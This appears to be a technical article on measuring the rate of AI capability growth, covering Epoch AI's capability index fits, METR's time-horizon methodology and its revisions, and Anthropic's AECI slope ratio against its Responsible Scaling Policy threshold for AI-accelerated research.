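| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at date t₀ |

Epoch fitted every curve to the earliest data and predicted all the later scores, then added one observation and repeated. The first fits used data up to June 2024 for the ECI, January 2024 for time horizons, September 2024 for maths and January 2025 for WeirdML. The main measure was the typical size of the prediction errors (the root mean square) over the next six months. An extra parameter always improves the fit to old data, but it improves predictions only if it captures a real pattern.

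Epoch also varied which models it included. One dataset contained only models that set a record on release, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two more used the record score for every day, with one keeping it flat between releases and the other raising it steadily from one record to the next. With steady rises, a company can't create an apparent speed-up by releasing the same progress in smaller steps.

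Epoch checked how robust each winner was by dropping one observation at a time, or one block of 10% of the daily data, and ranking the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns was added to the "best-performing" set. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique, without the guarantees of a formal test.

The reasoning split performed best on the first three metrics, and the global line performed best on WeirdML. On those three, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. These broad conclusions held for all four ways of choosing the data.

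So a constant rate since 2023 describes three of the metrics poorly. The study doesn't settle whether there were two steady speeds or a continuous speed-up, since several of the rising curves did nearly as well. The reasoning split also could have failed at fewer of the cut-off dates than the table suggests, because fitting a line to reasoning models requires at least two of them. The three metrics also overlap, since Ho and colleagues' list of benchmarks for the ECI method includes FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. The maths index is therefore partly the same evidence.

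Lewis suggests that the bend may come from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, and their scores rise about 1.5 times as steeply with ability as those of older benchmarks. The ECI's formula allows for steeper benchmarks but assumes that they all follow the same shape of curve. METR's suite has a similar change between very short tasks and longer ones, and the best models reached it at about the same time. In both cases the scale might be uneven at that level, which could produce a bend without any change in the models' rate of improvement.

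This would also explain why WeirdML, a single benchmark with no seam, showed no bend. But Epoch's WeirdML data may start too late to show one, and Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. A better test would run models from 2023 to 2026 on a single set of tasks with no gap or seam in difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch has also changed the ECI since its study, moving it to a Bayesian model in November 2026 to give better-justified uncertainty estimates.

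### A jump or a change of slope

A one-off jump in scores and a lasting change in slope look alike at first but lead to very different forecasts. If scores have been rising by 8 points a year, a jump of 6 points leaves later scores 6 points higher than they would have been. If the slope instead rises to 15 points a year, the gain is 7 points after one year and 35 after five.

If an analyst fits two lines to the scores and forces them to meet, a one-time jump shows up as a steeper second line and can be mistaken for a faster trend. Epoch AI fitted joined lines in the earlier study that dated the speed-up to April 2024. Across 17 record-setting models, the best-fitting pair rose at 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards. When Epoch resampled the data, the 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the bend covered 17 months.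 Suppose the true trend is 8 points a year with a single jump of 6, and the second line starts from the old trend on the day of the jump. Its slope after T years will be 8 + 9/T, which falls slowly from 17 after one year to 12.5 after two and 11 after three.

Letting the second line start at any height, as the reasoning split does, fixes this. Only the later points then determine its slope. If m points are evenly spaced Δ years apart and scatter around the line with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the slope is (σ/Δ)√(12/(m(m² − 1))). The table assumes one record every three months (Δ = 0.25) and σ = 2 index points.

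| Points after the break | Time from first to last | 95% margin on the new slope, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | ±11.1 |
| 4 | 9 months | ±7.0 |
| 5 | 12 months | ±5.0 |
| 6 | 15 months | ±3.7 |
| 8 | 21 months | ±2.4 |

If the old slope of 8 is known with little error and the true new slope is 15, five data points will show a lasting change about 80% of the time, and six about 95%. For a smaller change, from 8 to 11.5, reaching 80% takes eight points. Elapsed time matters more than the number of models. Six monthly releases cover only five months and leave a margin of ±11 on the slope, so a burst of new models soon after a jump is weak evidence about the slope.

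Automatic detection of acceleration can also produce false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress and usually detected it within two to three months by fitting joined lines. But in simulations with no acceleration, the method raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the method detected every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct (0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38)). Ho and colleagues recommend the method only as a prompt for further investigation.

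The ECI record shows how long it can take to tell the two explanations apart. Epoch AI gives a score of 142.28 for o1, which was released in December 2024, after most of any jump from reasoning training would have happened. By 17 November 2025 the highest score had risen to 150.33, a rate of 8.8 points a year. That was close to the old rate, so a jump alone could explain the data. Gemini 3 Pro raised the rate to 12.7 the next day. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, which puts the rate since o1 at between 13 and 14 points a year. If there had been only a jump, the rate should have stayed near 8.

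## METR's time horizon as a trend measure

The ECI's units are arbitrary, so a rise of 13 points a year means little to someone who doesn't know the scale. METR instead measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in minutes of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025), which found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

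### How METR estimates a horizon

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. The TH1.1 suite has 228 of them: 157 from the HCAST collection, 66 very short tasks, and five machine learning research problems from RE-Bench.

METR measures how long a task takes people by paying professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR recruits these people mainly through its staff's professional networks. They need a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant experience, and they must pass a qualifying task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. When METR has no usable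 times, it uses an estimate from an expert or researcher. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of tasks with estimated lengths at 29%.

METR then runs each model several times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, the curve is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

The left side is the log-odds of success. METR chooses h and β separately for each model to make the observed successes and failures as likely as possible. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks are similar, so METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

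The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). If a model's 80% horizon is one fifth of its 50% horizon, then (1/4)^(1/β) = 1/5, so β = ln 4/ln 5, or about 0.86. Doubling a task's length adds ln 2, about 0.69, to ln t. This lowers the log-odds of success by 0.86 × 0.69, or about 0.6, and multiplies the odds by 0.55. Real models are close to this. tdko quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies that each doubling lowers the log-odds by 0.57.

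With a slope of 0.6, success falls off gradually. The table shows the curve for a model with a two-hour horizon.

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about 35 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

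In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for frontier models and fits a straight line. If the line rises by b doublings a year, the doubling time is 1/b years. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates enter only at this stage, so the earlier steps don't force the horizons to grow exponentially. METR compared linear, exponential and faster-than-exponential fits on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two.

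### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long a model can work alone. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had been a coin flip, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks (2/64). Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all models and tasks. If attempts were independent, a curve like METR's would predict unanimous results in about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts, but 83% were unanimous. Running a model more times on the same tasks therefore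 adds little information, and its horizon depends mostly on which tasks METR included.

The human in METR's definition is someone new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, since experienced staff already know the code and would finish sooner. The task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. The tasks are nearly all technical and clearly specified, so the horizon alone is weak evidence of how much of a job a model could do inside a company.

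### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, removed 15 of them, changed 53 others and added 73 new ones. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that models could exploit. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

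A doubling time of D days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/D) a year. The table lists METR's doubling times for both versions and the yearly growth factor for each.

| Models released | TH1 doubling time | TH1 growth per year | TH1.1 doubling time | TH1.1 growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
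| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two figures in the top row are not independent, because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models and used the old TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

METR describes the post-2023 drop in doubling time, from 165 to 131 days, as progress being 20% more rapid. The doubling time did get about 21% shorter, but the growth rate is its inverse, so it rose by 26% (165/131 ≈ 1.26), from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8. The yearly multiple rose by 50%, from 4.6 to 6.9. All three percentages describe the same change, so "20% faster" growth is ambiguous unless the quantity is named.

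Moving from the TH1 task suite to TH1.1 changed METR's time horizon estimates for the same models, lowering them for older models and raising them for newer ones. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. Between that version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times on TH1 and 6.5 times on TH1.1, over the same period. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and that the two suites therefore measure slightly different trends.

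The move from Vivaria to new software, Inspect, mattered less. METR ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, and the horizons were nearly the same (116 and 119 minutes for OpenAI's o3, for example). Chance can produce larger differences. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, although METR found no statistically significant difference between its success rates in the two.

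The 95% intervals for the post-2023 doubling time are 129 to 211 days on TH1 and 107 to 161 days on TH1.1. The overlap doesn't mean the change is probably due to chance, because the intervals include the uncertainty from drawing an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of theirs. The start date affects the trend more than the version does. On TH1.1, moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 raises yearly growth from under 4-fold to 17-fold. METR gives no interval for the since-2024 figure, which is based on the fewest models.

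Because of these revisions, a quoted time horizon needs a version and date. For example, METR's published 50% horizons for o3 include 92, 94, 110 and 121 minutes.

### The March 2026 correction and other choices of curve

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its code had included regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. The penalty applied to β, which made every curve shallower than the data warranted. According to METR, the shallower curves raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones and lowered 80% horizons generally. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

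Its effect on the long-run trend is much smaller. Cutting the newest model's horizon by 20% removes 0.32 of a doubling, or about 5% of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

Another weakness of the logistic curve is that it predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, which models occasionally fail. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds as much to the fitting loss as ten failures on tasks rated at 50%, so a few such failures make the whole curve shallower. To demonstrate this, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

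METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The alternative that best predicted results on unseen task families used a single slope for all models. The changed estimates mostly stay within METR's published intervals, as much because the intervals are wide as because the estimates are robust.

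A few tasks can also change a model's horizon substantially. Removing the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10% but shortens Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop comes from the RE-Bench problems, including one on which Opus 4.6 always succeeded and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The high scores may well be genuine, since Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at optimisation problems like these, but a suite with fewer of them would have given it a much shorter horizon.

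### Long tasks and the 16-hour ceiling

TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, compared with six of the 14 in TH1. The lengths of the other 26 tasks in TH1.1 are estimates.

METR checked such estimates against measured times on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the best value for the true length, so a task estimated at eight hours could plausibly take two hours or 32. Times from single human attempts are noisy too, with 80% within a factor of three. The longest task lengths on such a list are likely to be overestimates, just as the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

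METR tried to estimate how much noise in the task lengths inflates the horizons. It added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to lengths with no noise. With the standard curve, this lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts little weight on the exact number and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. A cruder check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%. The noise adjustment hardly changed the horizons of models released before Opus 4.5, so the problem mainly affects the newest part of the trend.

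Longer horizons are also harder to measure because no task in TH1.1 is longer than 30 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling would still have a predicted success rate of 37% on a 30-hour task. The suite contains no tasks that such a model would nearly always fail, so the data can't show where its ability runs out, and the estimate has to rely on the assumed shape of the curve. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 already reached 66 hours. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, along with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

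Mythos Preview was also the last point on that chart, so TH1.1 can't support a claim that growth slowed or sped up after May 2026.

### Whether longer tasks are harder for models

A horizon in minutes is a good measure of ability only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR fits its curve on the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested that assumption on the 228 TH1.1 tasks and 26 models.

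They replaced the straight line with a spline, a curve that could bend but never fall, and used the same spline for every model. In a second version, they also used item response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items on one scale. This gave each task a difficulty based on which models solved it.

Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were all about equally hard for a model, while difficulty outside that range was close to METR's straight line. On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first increase is much easier.

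They checked their models on task families left out of the fitting. On all twelve measures, both versions had better average scores than a METR-style curve with a shared slope. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For individual models, most differences were too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest models, all the curves nearly coincide.

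The flat stretch matters for claims about 2023 and 2024. TH1.1 estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the frontier crossed most of the flat stretch between the releases of those two models. Over that period, a given gain in ability produced an unusually large rise in the horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons depart from METR's in this range, but their estimates of the models' abilities, before conversion into minutes, match METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). METR fits each model's curve to tasks of every length, so one flat stretch has little influence on it. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on this suite than of human time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

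*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human times that METR uses to measure task length. METR treats each time as exact, although some come from a few attempts and others are guesses. It also leaves out failed attempts, so if one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR records the task's length as two hours. This makes tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. METR acknowledges that bias but thinks its lengths are probably too long overall, because the people it hires lack the context that staff would have.

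ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and doubling times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons moved much more:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in human times | Intervals 14% wider |
| Count failed human attempts | 28–47% longer |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Up to 2.3 times longer or shorter |

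If every task length is too short by a factor of 1.4, every time horizon is too short by the same factor. Because the horizons are plotted on a logarithmic axis, this error lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that such an error could arise if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, but checking this requires data METR has not published. Suppose METR's estimates are right for 8-minute tasks, but the tasks it rates at 8 hours would take a typical professional 16 hours. METR would then count 5.9 doublings between them instead of 6.9, and a measured doubling time of 131 days should be about 112. Progress in typical-professional time would be faster than METR reports. Overestimating the length of long tasks would have the opposite effect. The 10% limit covers only the variations that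 ErnestScribbler could test.

### TH2 and tasks that need judgment

METR published its next update, TH2, on 20 November 2026. The post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models and abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Its full title includes the claim that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes some new tasks that would take people far longer than anything in the original suite and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities have continued to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding.

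The reported doubling time for TH2 is 3.6 months (about 110 days), or roughly 10-fold growth a year. Anyone who uses this figure should confirm it in METR's own post, along with its start date and interval. TH1.1 gave doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so 110 days could be a speed-up or a slowdown, depending on the period it covers. Summaries can confuse these estimates. Newsroom America says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original 2025 paper's headline figure was seven months. Four months is close to the TH1.1 figure for models since 2023.

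Even with the same start date, a difference between the two versions could come from the tasks. TH1.1, a much smaller revision, changed the post-2023 doubling time by a fifth. Nguyen and Fithian warn that beyond the current range, difficulty may not keep rising steadily with the time humans take. If difficulty is flat between, say, 30 and 100 hours, the horizon will rise quickly through that range with little gain in ability, and if difficulty rises steeply there, progress will seem to stall. The relation between time and difficulty has to be checked again on the new tasks. The human times also need checking, since Newsroom America describes the longest ones as estimated.

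The judgment tasks test a skill that earlier versions mostly left out. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Choosing a research direction is harder to train for than code or mathematics, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

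Two such tasks are too few to establish a trend. They measure performance at one date, and a model that improved from useless designs to nearly useful ones would score zero both times. They do show that a model can have a long time horizon on checkable work and still fail at other parts of AI research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI will spread gradually like earlier technologies, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. He also said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

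### Claims the time horizon can support

The time horizon gives good evidence of fast long-run growth on software tasks that a program can grade. The first GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes in TH1.1 (January 2026), and METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, roughly 200 times longer. Even if GPT-4's true horizon was at the top of its 95% interval (6.9 minutes) and Opus 4.6's was at the bottom of its own (5.3 hours), the ratio would still be 46. That is 5.5 doublings in just under three years, or about one every six months.

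Growth also seems to have been faster since 2023 than over the whole period since 2019, and a test on unseen data in Epoch AI's April 2026 study supports this. The new rate is much less certain. The TH1.1 interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to between 4.8-fold and 11-fold growth a year.

Claims about trends over a few months have much weaker support. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its time horizon was 1.3 doublings longer in METR's corrected figures. Without the public tasks, the lead is under 0.6 of a doubling, assuming the figure for Opus 4.5 stays the same. The claim that horizons more than doubled in under three months is true of METR's headline numbers, but it depends on a few optimisation problems.

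Testing a claim that one model has a longer time horizon than another requires a different calculation from the one behind METR's chart. METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, so the models' intervals can overlap even when their horizons differ. Resampling the same tasks for both models and calculating the ratio of their horizons each time would remove much of the variation that the choice of tasks causes in both results. METR's public run data make this possible for TH1.1.

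Claims about absolute levels are the least secure. "This model can do 12-hour tasks" could be off by a factor of two because of the human times alone, and the choice of tasks and humans could add more error. Forecast dates for a one-week or one-month horizon have the same problem. With a doubling time of 131 days, a twofold error in the level moves the date by 131 days.

A claim that the growth rate has changed is safest within one version of the suite, and testing it can take more than a year of data. Suppose METR adds a record-setting model every three months and the horizons scatter around the trend line by half a doubling, a factor of 1.4. Six models over 15 months would then estimate the growth rate with a 95% margin of about ±0.9 doublings a year. A 131-day doubling time is 2.8 doublings a year and an 89-day one is 4.1, so six models would distinguish the two about 80% of the time.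 With four models over nine months, the margin would be ±1.8, which is wider than the difference between the two rates.

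## Composite indices and Anthropic's acceleration chart

METR's time horizon comes from one suite of tasks, and TH1.1 ran short of hard tasks in May 2026. An index that pools many benchmarks can stay useful longer, because new tests can be added as old ones saturate. The ECI pools a few dozen benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, and a chart of AECI scores is the main public evidence that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to.

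### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Exam boards sometimes have to compare students who sat different papers. Item response theory does this by estimating the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, using students who answered both sets of questions as the link. Ho and colleagues apply a similar method to AI, with models as the students and whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Their formula is

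score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b is high if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a slightly better model then solves many more of them. The formula is easier to use by hand in log-odds form: ln(s/(1 − s)) = α_b(C_m − D_b), where s is the score.

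Suppose three models have these scores on two benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% |
| B | 73% | 50% |
| C | Not tested | 88% |

If we give X a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, each model's capability equals its log-odds on X, so A's is 0 and B's is 1. B scores 50% on Y, so Y's difficulty equals B's capability, 1. A's capability is one unit below that and its log-odds on Y are −2, so Y's slope is 2. C's log-odds on Y are 2, which at that slope puts its capability one unit above Y's difficulty, at 2. C has never taken X, but the formula predicts it would score 88%.

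Real scores don't fit exactly, so Ho and colleagues used least squares to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since its place on the scale would depend on too few scores.

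The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ECI sets those two models at 130 and 150, so one unit in the paper is worth about 24 index points. GPT-4.5's 2.09 converts to 136.7, and its score in Epoch AI's September 2026 data is 137.6, so later results hardly changed its score.

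A single number per model hides differences between companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. An index with more coding tests would therefore tend to favour Anthropic.

### When the benchmarks or the scoring change

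In the example above, suppose someone improves the harness for benchmark Y and reruns only model C, which now scores 95%. C's log-odds on Y rise from 2 to 2.94 and its estimated capability rises from 2 to 2.47, although the model hasn't changed. If all three models are rerun and their log-odds all rise by 0.94, the fit lowers Y's difficulty to 0.53 and the capability estimates don't change. An index can therefore absorb a scoring change that affects every model equally, but not one that affects only the models that were rerun.

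The scale's fixed points can make such a change look very odd. Suppose A and C are fixed at 130 and 150, which puts B at 140. After the partial rerun, C is still at 150 by definition, but B drops to 138.1, so B appears to have gotten worse between editions. Epoch's table gives no error range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-5 because it treats their scores as exact, and any error in them shows up in the other models' scores.

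New benchmarks are usually hard, so few models have done well on them yet, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. The estimates should improve as stronger models arrive, but the scores at the recent end of a trend line may then change too.

The ratio of two slopes depends on which models each line is fitted to and on the assumed S-shaped curve, but not on which models are used to set the scale.

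### How the split changes the headline

Epoch has published two pairs of slopes for the ECI. In its earlier study, it fitted two lines that join in April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year. For the newer pair, 6 and 14, it fitted separate lines to models with and without reasoning training. The September data can also be split in other ways.

| Split | Earlier rate | Later rate | Ratio |
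|---|---|---|---|
| Joined lines, bend in April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Separate lines by type of model | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Overall record-setters, before and after the first reasoning models | 2.3 | 14.2 | 6.2 |
| The same, without GPT-4 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 1.2 |

The first two rows differ partly because separate trend lines allow a jump between them. When OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, Epoch's line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. If the lines have to join, that gain appears as a steeper slope instead. The newer analysis also starts with GPT-4, which was far ahead of other models when it was released, and this lowers the estimated rate for the earlier period.

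Half of the ten models on Epoch's line for non-reasoning models came out after o1-mini, and none of those five was the best model available, so the line doesn't really show the frontier before reasoning models. If we keep only the models that held the overall record, five remain from before September 2024. Their scores rose by 2.3 points a year, or by 11.5 without GPT-4, though the 11.5 figure covers less than four months.

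The same index can therefore support the claims "progress doubled", "progress sped up sixfold" and "progress sped up by a fifth". The later rate barely changes between the rows, so nearly all of the disagreement is about the earlier rate. A similar problem comes up with Anthropic's chart.

### The AECI and the slope ratio

Anthropic builds the AECI in the same general way as the ECI but adds benchmarks of its own. Todd says Epoch's index uses 37 benchmarks and thinks Anthropic's probably uses more. Because the benchmarks differ, a score of 155 on the AECI doesn't mean the same thing as 155 on the ECI. Outsiders can't calculate a model's AECI because they can't see Anthropic's internal tests.

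To get the slope ratio, Anthropic fits one line to the models that advanced its own frontier before a chosen date and another to those that did so after it, then divides the second slope by the first. In spring 2026, the line through its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced about two months after Opus 4.6, was 5.8 points above that line, a lead of about five months at the old rate.

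Claude Opus 4.7 came out soon afterwards and was only 1.0 point above the same line, which Anthropic considered within the error. It did not affect the slope ratio, because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. The rule makes sense for measuring the best the company can do, but it also means that a later model on the old trend does not lower a ratio that a strong model has raised.

Because so few models come after the break, the ratio depends heavily on the date chosen for it. If progress followed the old line until T years before Mythos Preview and then rose in a straight line to that model's score, the ratio is 1 + 5.8/(13.6T).

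| Start of the faster line | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 months before (Opus 4.6) | 3.6 |
| 4.5 months before (Opus 4.5) | 2.1 |
| 12 months before | 1.4 |

Todd notes that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch's index. This can be consistent with the acceleration in Anthropic's chart, because Epoch's trend line follows the best model from any company, and Anthropic was behind it. When Opus 4.6 came out, it scored 155.0, while the trend line was at 157.1. A model could therefore rise well above Anthropic's own trend while mostly catching up with other companies.

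### The threshold at stake

The ratio matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, in Cotra's paraphrase of the July 2026 version, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and the change must be "plausibly attributable" to AI doing the research.

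A forecast can therefore trigger the threshold. The comparison is with the *fastest* sustained earlier rate, which may be well above the average. In Epoch's data, Anthropic's best public score rose by an average of 13.2 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, but by 21.9 points a year from October 2024 to February 2025. Doubling would mean 26 points a year from the first rate or 44 from the second. Four months is probably too short to count as sustained, but the paraphrase gives no minimum.

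In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version of the report. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called an overall speed-up above two "plausible". METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

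METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, so a sharp cutoff at 2 is bound to cause this kind of disagreement.

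### What METR did and found

METR worked on its assessment of 5 November 2026 from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny, METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

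METR didn't test the unreleased models. Brinsa reports that it neither asked for nor received access to them, and worked from records and interviews. METR's AECI figures for those models therefore come from Anthropic's own benchmark runs. Unreleased models have no release date, so the chart places them by the date they became available to most Anthropic employees.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which drops the limit to well-specified tasks and changes the comparison period.

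Several different ranges surround the estimate, and they are easy to mix up.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate of the AECI slope ratio |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% interval, for uncertainty in each model's score only |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Estimates under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed |
| 1.4 | Estimate with models from all developers |
| 1.3 to 3 | Overall rates that would not have surprised METR, using all its evidence |

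The 1.1 to 2.9 range, which comes from the assumed shape of the curve, is the most worrying of these because most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. On the S-shape, a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 55% adds only 0.20, so the first counts as almost four times as much progress. On a straight line, the two would count the same. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so a growing share of recent progress is in the part of the curve where this choice matters most.

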